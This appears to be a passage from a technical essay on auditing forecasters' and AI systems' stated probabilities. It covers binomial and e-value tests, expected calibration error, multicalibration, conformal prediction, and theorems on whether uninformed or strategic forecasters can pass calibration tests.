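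This condition is weaker than forbidding Dutch books. A trader may make a guaranteed profit from a contradiction today, but can't accumulate unlimited profit from such contradictions over time. For example, if no fast method can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. If it kept assigning 20%, a trader could sell shares in those claims every day and make money indefinitely.

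Logical inductors also learn what their own probabilities are. For example, if each day has a new sentence stating "today's probability for this sentence is below 1/2", a logical inductor's probabilities for these sentences approach 1/2. In the market, a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 1/2. This restriction serves much the same purpose as the open intervals do for Christiano and colleagues.

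Each day's prices are computable, so a checker with enough time could rerun the algorithm and confirm that it produced a particular number. The checker could also study the proof that the algorithm is a logical inductor. But no one can tell from a finite record of prices whether an unknown agent is a logical inductor, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether the criterion holds. An agent could assign a probability of 1 to each of two contradictory sentences for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion.

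Full coherence holds only in the limit. Other properties hold approximately after some finite time, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on that time are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. A user who asks for a probability today therefore gets no useful guarantee about it, even from an agent that provably satisfies the criterion.

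## Testing stated probabilities against outcomes

An auditor with a record of an agent's claims and their outcomes can test the agent's stated probabilities without knowing how the agent produced them. The test is simplest when the agent gives every claim the same probability.

### Counting how many claims came true

Suppose an auditor collects 100 claims that an assistant made at 90% and finds that 78 of them are true. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* true claims would be

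C(100, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 78 gives 0.00031, or about one in 3,200. An auditor who would have objected just as strongly to a count far above 90 should roughly double that figure. Either way, 78 is strong evidence of overconfidence. By the usual 95% standard, the count is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 69% and 86%.

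The calculation depends heavily on the claims being independent. If they came in 50 pairs, with both claims in a pair resting on the same fact and so always true or false together, the probability of a count of 78 or lower would be 0.9%. If they came in twenty such groups of five, it would be about 4%.

Independence is an extra assumption when the agent makes all its claims before learning any outcomes. If it learns each outcome before making the next claim and still says 90% every time, its claims imply independence, because they imply that earlier mistakes don't change the chance that the next claim is correct. An agent that knows its mistakes come in clusters should state a lower probability after making one.

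### When the answer key is wrong

The auditor also needs to know which claims are true. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two language models the same 100 trivia questions and scored the answers automatically against a published answer key. They then checked by hand every answer marked wrong and found that four of one model's answers and three of the other's were right. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting these scores and removing one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other.

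Meyer and colleagues say that the corrections also substantially improved the models' apparent calibration, but they don't report the calibration error from before the corrections. They looked only for correct answers that had been marked wrong. Any incorrect answers that had been marked right stayed that way, so the audit could only raise a model's score.

Mistakes were more common when a language model did the marking. In one test, the model marked 20 of 100 biographical claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts.

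A few such mistakes can change the result of a calibration test. If five of the 22 "false" claims in the earlier example were actually true, the number of true claims would be 83, and the probability of a count that low would rise from 0.03% to about 2%. Collecting more claims doesn't help. If an answer key marks 5% of true claims as false, a perfectly calibrated agent will appear to be right about 85.5% of the time when it says 90%. With 1,000 claims, a test at the 5% significance level would reject that agent as miscalibrated more than 99% of the time.

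### Checking the results as they arrive

The binomial test assumes that the auditor decides in advance how many claims to collect, but an auditor may instead check the results every week and stop as soon as they seem conclusive. With a standard test that has a 5% error rate, checking ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of rejecting a calibrated agent to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a calibrated agent eventually.

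Tests built on e-values avoid this. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, construct one for stated probabilities, and it's easiest to understand as a bet:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar.
2. The agent states a probability *P*.
3. Before seeing the outcome, the auditor picks a different probability *q*.
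4. A true claim multiplies the auditor's money by *q*/*P*, and a false one multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *P*).

If *P* is right, the average multiplier is *P* × *q*/*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *P*) = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality limits the chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars in such a game to at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the money after every claim, stop at any time, and reject the agent's claims if the money reaches 20 dollars, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

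Suppose the auditor starts with 1 dollar and picks *q* = 0.8 against an assistant that always says 90%. Each true claim multiplies the money by about 0.89, and each false one doubles it. After 78 true and 22 false claims, the auditor has about 429 dollars, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 1/429, or 0.0023. This is weaker evidence than the binomial test's 0.00031, but the auditor is free to stop early. Against an assistant that is right 78% of the time, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 50 claims.

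An auditor who picked *q* = 0.5 would have less than a hundredth of a cent left after the same hundred claims, even though the assistant is overconfident, because the bet was too extreme. One solution is to divide the dollar among several values of *q*, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. Henzi and colleagues instead learn *q* from earlier claims, assuming only that claims with higher stated probabilities come true at least as often. Their test can also combine claims made at different probabilities, because each bet uses the probability stated for that claim.

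The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard method in medicine, sorts predictions into groups and compares the expected and actual number of events in each. For one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005, it gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, depending on how the groups were drawn. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the predictions are calibrated.) A researcher could therefore have chosen groups that showed strong evidence of miscalibration or groups that showed none. A test based on e-values needs no groups, and it found clear evidence that the original predictions were miscalibrated. In simulations, however, it detected miscalibration less often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did.

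Bets are also harder to combine when new ones are placed before earlier ones settle. If an agent forecasts inflation a year ahead and issues a new forecast every month, twelve forecasts are open at once, and a single shock can make all of them wrong. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), multiplying the e-values is then not valid if the auditor can stop the test at any time. One remedy is to shrink each e-value by a correction factor, but this makes the test much weaker.

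After a system's release, an auditor may care more about whether its calibration is getting worse. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes an e-value monitor that raises an alarm when the relationship between forecasts and outcomes changes. The monitor won't flag a model that has been overconfident by the same amount from the start, so it can't replace an initial audit.

### Very small probabilities

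As mentioned earlier, ruling out a one-in-a-million chance of harm takes about three million uses without harm. For any chance *p* per use, the auditor needs (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability of *n* independent uses without harm, to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the failure rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. Putting it below one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials if one of them causes harm.

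A system claimed to have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm per use passes this test if it completes three million uses without harm. If the claim is exactly right, the system will pass only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true chance of harm would have to be about one in 28 million. A developer therefore has to build a system much safer than the level they want to demonstrate.

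An auditor who wants only to shift the odds between two possible harm rates needs less evidence when those rates are ordinary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 138 prompts that produce no harm double the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 458 multiply them by ten. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for both. But the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so doubling the odds that the rate is one in two million rather than one in a million would take about 1.4 million.

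Suppose harm requires two safeguards to fail, and about 3,000 tests of each show that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. If the failures are independent, the auditor can multiply the two bounds and conclude that the chance of both failing is below one in a million. But the same unusual input might defeat both safeguards, so without evidence of independence the auditor can conclude only that the chance is below one in a thousand, and *R-BED* recommends using this weaker bound.

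All these figures also hold only if the trials resemble actual use. Three million harmless conversations with ordinary users provide little evidence about what happens when a user is trying to cause harm.

### Expected calibration error

Most agents state many different probabilities, and an auditor may want a single number for how far they are from calibrated. The usual choice is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The auditor sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its number of claims:

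ECE = Σ over bins *b* of (*n_b*/*n*) × |share true in *b* − average confidence in *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of claims in bin *b* and *n* is the total. The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins, as in this example:

| Stated probability | Claims | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 100 | 80 | 0.08 too low |
| 0.78 | 100 | 70 | 0.08 too high |
| 0.82 | 100 | 90 | 0.08 too low |
| 0.88 | 100 | 80 | 0.08 too high |

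With bins from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence matches the share of true claims in each bin, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, each row falls in its own bin and the ECE is 0.08.

Narrow bins cause a different problem, because chance inflates the ECE when each bin holds few claims. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 claims at slightly different probabilities, all very close to 0.9. With all the claims in one bin, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.02. With ten bins of ten claims, the average is about 0.07. With one claim per bin, it is about 0.18, because each true claim contributes a gap of about 0.1 and each false one a gap of about 0.9.

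*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. Smoothing the data instead of sorting it into bins can also change the measured error. For one set of outputs, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.997 and a smoothed ECE of 0.396.

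#### Distance from calibration

Even without bins, small changes in stated probabilities can cause large changes in expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose an agent gives 0.49 to fifty false statements and 0.51 to fifty true ones. Its ECE is 0.49, because none of the statements at 0.49 are true and all of those at 0.51 are. If the agent changed each answer by 0.01, to 0.5, its ECE would be 0, because half of the hundred statements are true.

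Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance from calibration instead. This is the average amount by which an agent's probabilities differ from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated agent. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is at most 0.01, because changing every answer to 0.5 would make the agent perfectly calibrated. For the table above, it is at most 0.03, because the agent could replace the first two numbers with 0.75 and the last two with 0.85.

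An auditor can't calculate this distance exactly from probabilities and outcomes alone, because the nearest calibrated agent might assign different probabilities to two questions that the actual agent gave the same probability. Whether it could do so depends on how the questions differ. Błasiok and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical records even though the distance in one is roughly the square root of the distance in the other.

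The auditor can still bound the distance, because it is never more than the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. For the table, this bound is 0.10 with the wide bins and 0.13 with the narrow ones, both well above the 0.03 needed.

A more precise measure is the smooth calibration error, which can also be interpreted as a bet. For each stated probability *v*, the auditor chooses a stake between −1 and 1, and the profit is the stake multiplied by (outcome − *v*), where the outcome is 1 or 0. The error is the highest average profit the auditor can make if the stake can't change faster than *v*. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, an auditor without this restriction could stake −1 on one number and 1 on the other, for an average profit of 0.49, which is the ECE. With the restriction, the two stakes can differ by at most 0.02, so the average profit is at most 0.0049. Small changes to an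 agent's answers therefore can't cause a large change in the smooth calibration error.

In *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) use this measure to build a test that distinguishes a perfectly calibrated agent from one that is at least a chosen distance away. The smallest distance the test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* claims, and they show that no test can do fundamentally better. The computing time grows only slightly faster than *n*.

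By contrast, an auditor cannot test unbinned ECE with any finite number of claims without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with stated probability. If every claim has a slightly different stated probability, the auditor sees only one outcome for each. Binned ECE is testable but needs more data than the distance measure. Detecting an error one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many claims with the distance measure and at least about 300 times as many with binned ECE.

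### Calibration within groups

Whichever measure the auditor uses, calibration over all claims can hide serious errors in some of them. Suppose a medical model gives 10,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease and 1,000 of them become ill. The model is calibrated overall, but if 60 of the 200 patients with a particular medical history become ill, the rate in that group is 30%, three times the model's estimate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a similar case to argue that nobody should rely on such a model for those patients.

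Calibration within groups also matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims at 90% confidence, and a mistake causes a loss of 1 for ninety of the claims and 100 for the other ten. A user would expect a total loss of 0.1 × 90 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 109. If only the ten high-loss claims are false, the agent is still calibrated but the total loss is 1,000. Höltgen proves that the expected and actual totals match if the predictions are calibrated on every set of events with the same payoff.

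Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires an agent to be calibrated within every group in a chosen set, and the groups may overlap. For example, among patients over 60 to whom the agent gives a 10% risk of illness, 10% must become ill, and the same must hold for women, smokers and any other group in the set.

A longer list of groups makes the claim stronger, but checking it takes more data. Suppose an auditor wants to measure the accuracy of claims made at 90% to within three percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error in any group. The cases have ten independent yes-or-no traits, such as "over 60", each present in half the cases.

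| What the auditor checks | Groups | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| All claims together | 1 | About 380 |
| People with each trait, and people without it | 20 | About 1,800 |
| Every combination of the ten traits | 1,024 | About 1.7 million |
| Each individual case | One per case | No number is enough |

The second row requires fewer claims than the third because its groups overlap, so each claim counts towards ten groups instead of one. The auditor also needs more claims per group as the number of groups grows, because each test must be stricter to limit false alarms. If each group were tested separately at a 5% error rate, about 50 of 1,024 calibrated groups would fail by chance.

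*Bet on Features* (2026) uses e-values to test a similar range of requirements for forecasts of quantities, from calibration over all cases (the weakest) to calibration on a full list of features (the strongest). Rejecting calibration on a particular feature is more informative to the auditor than rejecting it overall, because it shows where the forecaster goes wrong.

#### Searching for the worst group

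An auditor who suspects that an AI system does badly in a particular group can save data by testing that group first. Zhou and colleagues test the hypothesis that the system performs well enough in *every* group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. At each step, the auditor uses earlier results to choose a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will do badly. If the hypothesis is true, each bet is fair or unfavourable to the auditor, so switching groups doesn't raise the false alarm rate. In some of their experiments, 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

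They test accuracy rather than calibration, but bets against stated probabilities work the same way. The auditor can choose which claim to bet on next, as long as the choice comes before the outcome.

Finding a group in which the system does badly disproves the hypothesis that it performs well in every group. If the auditor finds no such group, the system may be sound or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore test separately whether the auditor's search is succeeding. They prove that passing this audit shows good performance in every group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually home in on a bad group whenever one exists.

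#### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, generalises these requirements. It compares a list of cases, each with an agent's stated probability and the real outcome, to a copy in which coin flips replace the outcomes. For a claim at 90%, the coin comes up "true" with probability 0.9. The agent passes if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the two lists.

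What passing shows depends on which tests are used. As Gopalan and Hu explain, an agent is perfectly calibrated exactly when its real and simulated outcomes have the same joint distribution with its stated probabilities. If the tests also use whether each case belongs to a chosen group, passing for every group is equivalent to multicalibration. For the medical model, a test that uses only the 10% figures finds 10% of patients ill in both lists. When the test also uses their medical history, it finds that 30% of the 200 patients are ill in the real list, compared with about 10% in the simulated one.

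Tests of calibration within groups are also harder to pass without knowledge. An agent can be calibrated across all cases by always stating the overall frequency or by adjusting its numbers to its own record of successes, but neither strategy necessarily works within every group. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration on a rich enough collection of groups guarantees good predictions under many ways of scoring mistakes, which ordinary calibration does not.

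#### Why individual probabilities can't be certified

The strongest requirement would be that every probability is right, but no amount of outcome data can establish this without further assumptions. Suppose an agent assigns 90% to every claim in a population so large that no claim ever comes up twice. If each claim has its own 90% chance of being true, the agent's probabilities are exactly right. But if it is already settled which claims are true, and these make up 90% of the population, scattered without any pattern, then each probability should have been 0 or 1. A random sample looks the same in both situations, so no test on outcomes can tell them apart.

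The same ambiguity affects the Brier score. Gopalan and Hu observe that a poor score may mean the events are random or that they follow rules too complex for the predictor to learn.

Assumptions can make individual probabilities testable. For example, if similar patients have similar risks, an auditor can pool each patient with those most like them. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the auditor's judgment of which patients are similar, and outcome data can only partly test that judgment.

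### Conformal prediction

A system can give a set of answers, with a stated 90% chance that the set contains a correct one, instead of a probability for one answer. Conformal prediction constructs such sets with a guarantee that holds for any finite sample, however poor the underlying model is.

Suppose a model ranks possible answers to each question from best to worst. The auditor wants to know how many answers to show a user so that at least one is right 90% of the time:

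1. Collect 99 questions and record the rank of the first correct answer to each.
2. Sort the 99 ranks and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 4.
3. For each new question, show the top four answers.

With *n* questions and a target of 1 − *α*, the auditor takes the rank in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This holds, for example, if they are independent draws from the same source. Exchangeability makes the new question's rank equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when it is sorted with the 99 others. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and ties can only increase that chance. Whenever it is among them, the set contains a correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its sets will be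 larger. The argument no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of question after release.

The 90% is an average over new questions and over possible samples of 99 old ones. With an unlucky sample, the sets could contain a correct answer for closer to 84% of new questions. The share can also differ between groups of questions. If four fifths of the questions are easy, the sets could contain a correct answer for 98% of the easy questions and only 58% of the hard ones while still averaging 90%.

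High targets need a lot of data. With fewer than 99 old questions, only the full list of answers can have a 99% guarantee. For a failure rate of one in a million, the auditor needs at least 999,999 old questions.

#### Coverage for every case

A user would prefer a guarantee for the specific question they are asking. Statisticians have proved that when the same case almost never recurs, no method can provide this for every possible distribution of data and still be informative.

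For any question and any candidate answer, we can imagine a changed world in which that answer is correct for that question and a tiny group of others very similar to it. If the group is small enough, the auditor's sample will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method will behave as it did before. But the guarantee must hold in the changed world too, so the method must already have been including that answer at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other candidate answer, so for a yes-or-no question, the set must contain both "yes" and "no" at least 80% of the time. A method could satisfy the guarantee by ignoring the question and listing every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

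As with calibration, an auditor can compromise by grouping questions. Running the procedure separately for easy and hard questions guarantees 90% in each group, if there are enough old questions of both kinds.

#### Verifying only some of the answers

Checking answers is often the most laborious part of the test. A person may have to read every passage a search engine returns, or work through a mathematical solution. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) show that an auditor can skip many of these checks and still get exactly the same prediction sets.

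The method works because the auditor needs only one entry in the sorted list of ranks. Suppose an auditor has five questions and wants the smallest number of answers per question that includes a correct one for at least four of them. The auditor first checks the top answer to every question and finds one that is correct. The auditor then checks the second answers to the other four questions and finds three that are correct. After these nine checks, the auditor knows that two answers per question are enough. Finding the first correct answer to the fifth question would have brought the total to 17 checks without changing the result.

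Yu and colleagues compared this with checking one question at a time and stopping as soon as the result was certain. In their main tests on document search, mathematics problems and the choice of model settings, their method needed 15% to 82% fewer checks. They also proved that, for a high coverage target and a finite cutoff, it always needs fewer than twice the minimum number of checks that could have settled the result.

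The auditor may skip these checks only because no result could change the cutoff. If the auditor instead leaves out questions because they are hard to verify, and the model does worse on those questions, the remaining sample will make the model look better than it is.

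## Whether a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without saying anything useful, like Cal in the first section, who always said 50%. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated there too, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could forecast perfectly.

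In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without even knowing how often it rains. A forecaster who always says 50% does need to know that it rains on half the days, and would soon fail the test if it started raining every day.

### Calibration against any weather

A forecaster can easily pass some tests by using only past outcomes and forecasts. Suppose an auditor checks only whether the average forecast is close to the share of wet days. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni describe a forecaster who compares the number of wet days so far with the sum of past forecasts. The forecaster says 100% if the number of wet days is larger, 0% if it is smaller, and 50% if the two are equal. The two totals then never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a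 percentage point of the share of wet days.

A calibration test is harder to pass because it checks each stated probability separately. An opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster who predicted traffic jams faces the same problem, because drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is high.

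Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired, whatever the weather does. This holds even against an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and sees all past forecasts, provided the opponent cannot see the random choice itself, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*.

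*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* shows that a forecaster needs very little randomness to pass, because its method randomises only between two neighbouring numbers. Suppose there have been five more wet days than predicted among the days with a 40% forecast, and five fewer among those with a 41% forecast. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 41%. If it rains, the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 41% shrinks by 0.59, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, the excess shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.41. In both cases the total imbalance grows by an average of only 0.005, so an opponent who controls the weather gains almost nothing from it.

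The forecaster can always find such a pair, or a number that is already in balance. It can't have rained too rarely on days with a 0% forecast or too often on days with a 100% forecast, so somewhere between 0% and 100% the record must change from too much rain to too little.

### The minimax argument

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that such a strategy exists:

1. Treat forecasting as a game that lasts *T* days. Each day, an opponent called the rainmaker chooses wet or dry, and the forecaster chooses one of *N* evenly spaced probabilities. With *N* = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster's penalty is the expected calibration error (ECE), with a separate bin for each probability.
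2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest available number.
3. Rounding would then add at most 1/(2*N*) to the expected penalty, and chance would add at most ½√(*N*/*T*). If the game lasts at least *N*³ days, the total is at most 1/*N*.
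4. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply with an expected penalty of at most 1/*N*. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster must also have a *single* randomised strategy that achieves this against every rainmaker.

An error of at most 0.1 therefore takes 1,000 days, and an error of at most 0.01 takes a million.

The last step is valid because the game has finitely many possible strategies and the players can randomise. The same form of inference fails in general. As Hart observes, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. Hart reports that editors repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because they thought the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published seven years after the technical report.

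### Why other tests fail too

Calibration plays only a small part in this argument. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could announce the true probabilities and pass any test that the truth passes. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used this idea to show that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed deadline. Their theorem applies to an auditor who tests one forecaster at a time, under these conditions:

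1. Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The auditor rules out no process in advance.
2. The auditor uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, and ignores what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
3. The forecaster knows the test beforehand, or at least knows the probabilities with which the auditor will choose among several tests.
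4. The forecaster can randomise and has unlimited computing power.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can then pass with probability at least 1 − *ε* − *δ* on every possible sequence of outcomes, for any *δ* > 0, and the auditor can't prevent this by using a longer record.

The theorem covers tests that check calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain. It also covers the betting tests described earlier if the forecaster knows the auditor's betting rule. Such a test rejects true probabilities at most 5% of the time and uses only the forecasts actually made.

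Harsher penalties don't deter an ignorant forecaster either. Suppose failing costs 20 and the test wrongly fails an informed forecaster 5% of the time. The informed forecaster expects to lose 1, so the auditor must pay at least 1 to attract that forecaster. But an ignorant forecaster can keep the expected loss barely above 1, so any payment above 1 can attract the ignorant one too.

To pass a demanding calibration test, a forecaster who starts out ignorant may have to learn the patterns it checks. If it rains every other day and the test checks odd and even days separately, the forecaster must eventually forecast a nearly 100% chance of rain before wet days and nearly 0% before dry ones. But passing is not evidence that the forecaster knew anything beforehand or will predict other patterns well.

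### Ways out

#### Asking for the whole theory

An auditor can drop the second condition by requiring a complete theory at the start, including claims such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of such theories that rarely rejects a true theory and that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Human forecasters seldom have a complete theory, but if the forecaster is a computer program, an auditor with a copy can run it on hypothetical weather to see what it would predict.

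Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, object that the known tests are computationally infeasible, in some cases because there is no limit on how many steps a test can take.

#### Restricting the permitted theories

The auditor can also rule out some processes in advance. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of rain each day is either at least 90% or at most 10%, and forecasters may announce only such numbers. The auditor can then check whether the weather the forecaster called more likely occurred on at least 80% of days. Over a long record, an informed forecaster will almost always pass. But if coin tosses decided the weather, any forecaster would be right on only about half the days. So for every ignorant strategy, there is some sequence of wet and dry days on which it almost certainly fails.

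The minimax argument fails here because the best reply to coin tosses is 50%, which the rules forbid. But Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem still holds if the permitted probabilities fill an interval, such as 20% to 60%.

If the assumption about the weather is wrong, the auditor may reject correct forecasts. A very strong assumption can also make the forecaster unnecessary. For example, if every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, the auditor can estimate that chance from past weather records.

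Auditors of AI assistants can often also collect all the claims before revealing any outcomes, so that the assistant can't use earlier outcomes to correct an imbalance. A binomial test of those claims still requires them to be independent.

#### Comparing two forecasters

An auditor can compare two forecasters if at least one of them may know the true probabilities. One way is to play the betting game from the previous section, using the second forecaster's probabilities to set the bets against the first. If the first forecaster's probabilities are true, the bets are unlikely ever to make much money, whatever the second forecaster says. In the place where it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% and bets against a forecaster who knows the pattern loses half their remaining money each day, and after ten days has less than a thousandth of what they started with.

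The comparison identifies the better forecaster, who may still know very little. It requires both forecasters to commit to their numbers before seeing each other's. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days for which an expert forecasts a 90% chance of rain. Someone who copies the expert but changes each 90% to 70% will have a better average Brier score on those days, 0.21 against the expert's 0.25. Hart mentions a method, calibeating, that guarantees this kind of improvement over any miscalibrated forecaster.

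#### Limiting computing power

The minimax theorem establishes that an ignorant forecaster has a winning strategy, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. In the published version of their paper, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) present a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems. The simplest example, from the 2006 version, uses factoring:

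1. The auditor reads the outcomes, a string of zeros and ones, as a whole number followed by a list of other numbers.
2. If the list does not give the prime factors of the first number, the forecaster passes.
3. If it does, the auditor calculates the probability that the forecasts gave to those factors after the first number had appeared. The forecaster fails if this is below 5%.

For example, if the outcomes encode the numbers 8,051, 83 and 97, the auditor only has to check that 83 times 97 is 8,051 and that both factors are prime. Computers can do this quickly even for very large numbers.

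Suppose a test presents a number and fails a forecaster if the number's factors come next after the forecaster gave them a probability below 5%. An informed forecaster, who states the true probabilities, fails less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster has to pass even if the factors are certain to come next, so its forecasts must give them a probability of at least 5%, whatever the number is. Anyone could then generate random continuations from the forecasts and have a 95% chance of finding the factors in about 60 attempts. This would break many of the codes that protect communications, because they rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

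Fortnow and Vohra's strongest test treats the outcomes as the transcript of an interactive proof. A forecaster without knowledge could pass only by predicting the messages of a prover who can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE.

These tests prove that an auditor can exploit a forecaster's limited computing power, but they have little practical use. Weather records don't normally contain factorisations, so almost any forecaster would pass. Limited computing power doesn't stop an uninformed forecaster from passing calibration tests, because *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that a polynomial-time strategy is known for passing each of them.

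### When an informed forecaster gains by lying

Forecasters who know the true probabilities can also have a reason to misstate them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, shown here with added numbers. Coin tosses decide the weather for the first 100 days, the next 100 days are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to be wet. An honest forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, then 0%, then 100%. If 55 of the first 100 days are wet, the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.017. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on ten of the days that are certain to be dry. The 50% forecasts then cover 110 days, of which 55 are wet, so the ECE is 0.

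Gokul and colleagues ask whether a better measure could remove this incentive. They call a measure complete if the expected error of calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows, and sound if the expected error of miscalibrated forecasts does not. A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can never lower the expected error by stating different ones. Three of these researchers, Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu, had already shown that a measure can have all three properties when forecasters state all their probabilities at once. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can have all three when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

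#### Repairing a rare history

Suppose coin tosses decide the weather for ten days, and the next ten are certain to be wet. The first ten days have a one-in-1,024 chance of all being dry. If they are, an honest forecaster's record will show ten forecasts of 50% with no rain, followed by ten correct forecasts of 100%. The forecaster can instead make the record look perfectly calibrated by continuing to say 50%, because ten of the twenty days will be wet.

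A forecaster who lies only after this rare history has a lower expected ECE than one who is always honest. Over a long enough period, the same is true of any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the days.

For measures that take order into account, Gokul and colleagues use a different argument:

1. Compare two ways of producing a record when half the days are wet on average. In the first, the forecast is always 50%. In the second, it is 50% before dry days and 100% before wet ones. The first is calibrated and the second is not, because it never rains after a forecast of 50%. On long enough records, a complete and sound measure must give the second a higher expected error.
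2. Start with the first way and switch one day at a time to the second, beginning with day one. The expected error must rise at some step.
3. The only change at that step is that, if the day is wet, the forecast is 100% instead of 50%.
4. There must therefore be a history after which rain is certain but a forecast of 50% gives a lower expected error than the true 100%.

#### What approximate truthfulness recovers

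That history may be so rare that the incentive hardly matters. For coin tosses, the gain the proof guarantees falls by more than half with each additional day.

Gokul and colleagues therefore construct measures that are complete, sound and almost truthful. For one of them, they start with the smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. They subtract a tolerance for chance errors and set any negative result to zero. Over a long record, an honest forecaster then almost always scores zero and has almost nothing to gain by lying. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score, so that the possible gain from lying is also small relative to the total error. As the record grows, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest that any strategy could achieve approaches 1 very quickly.

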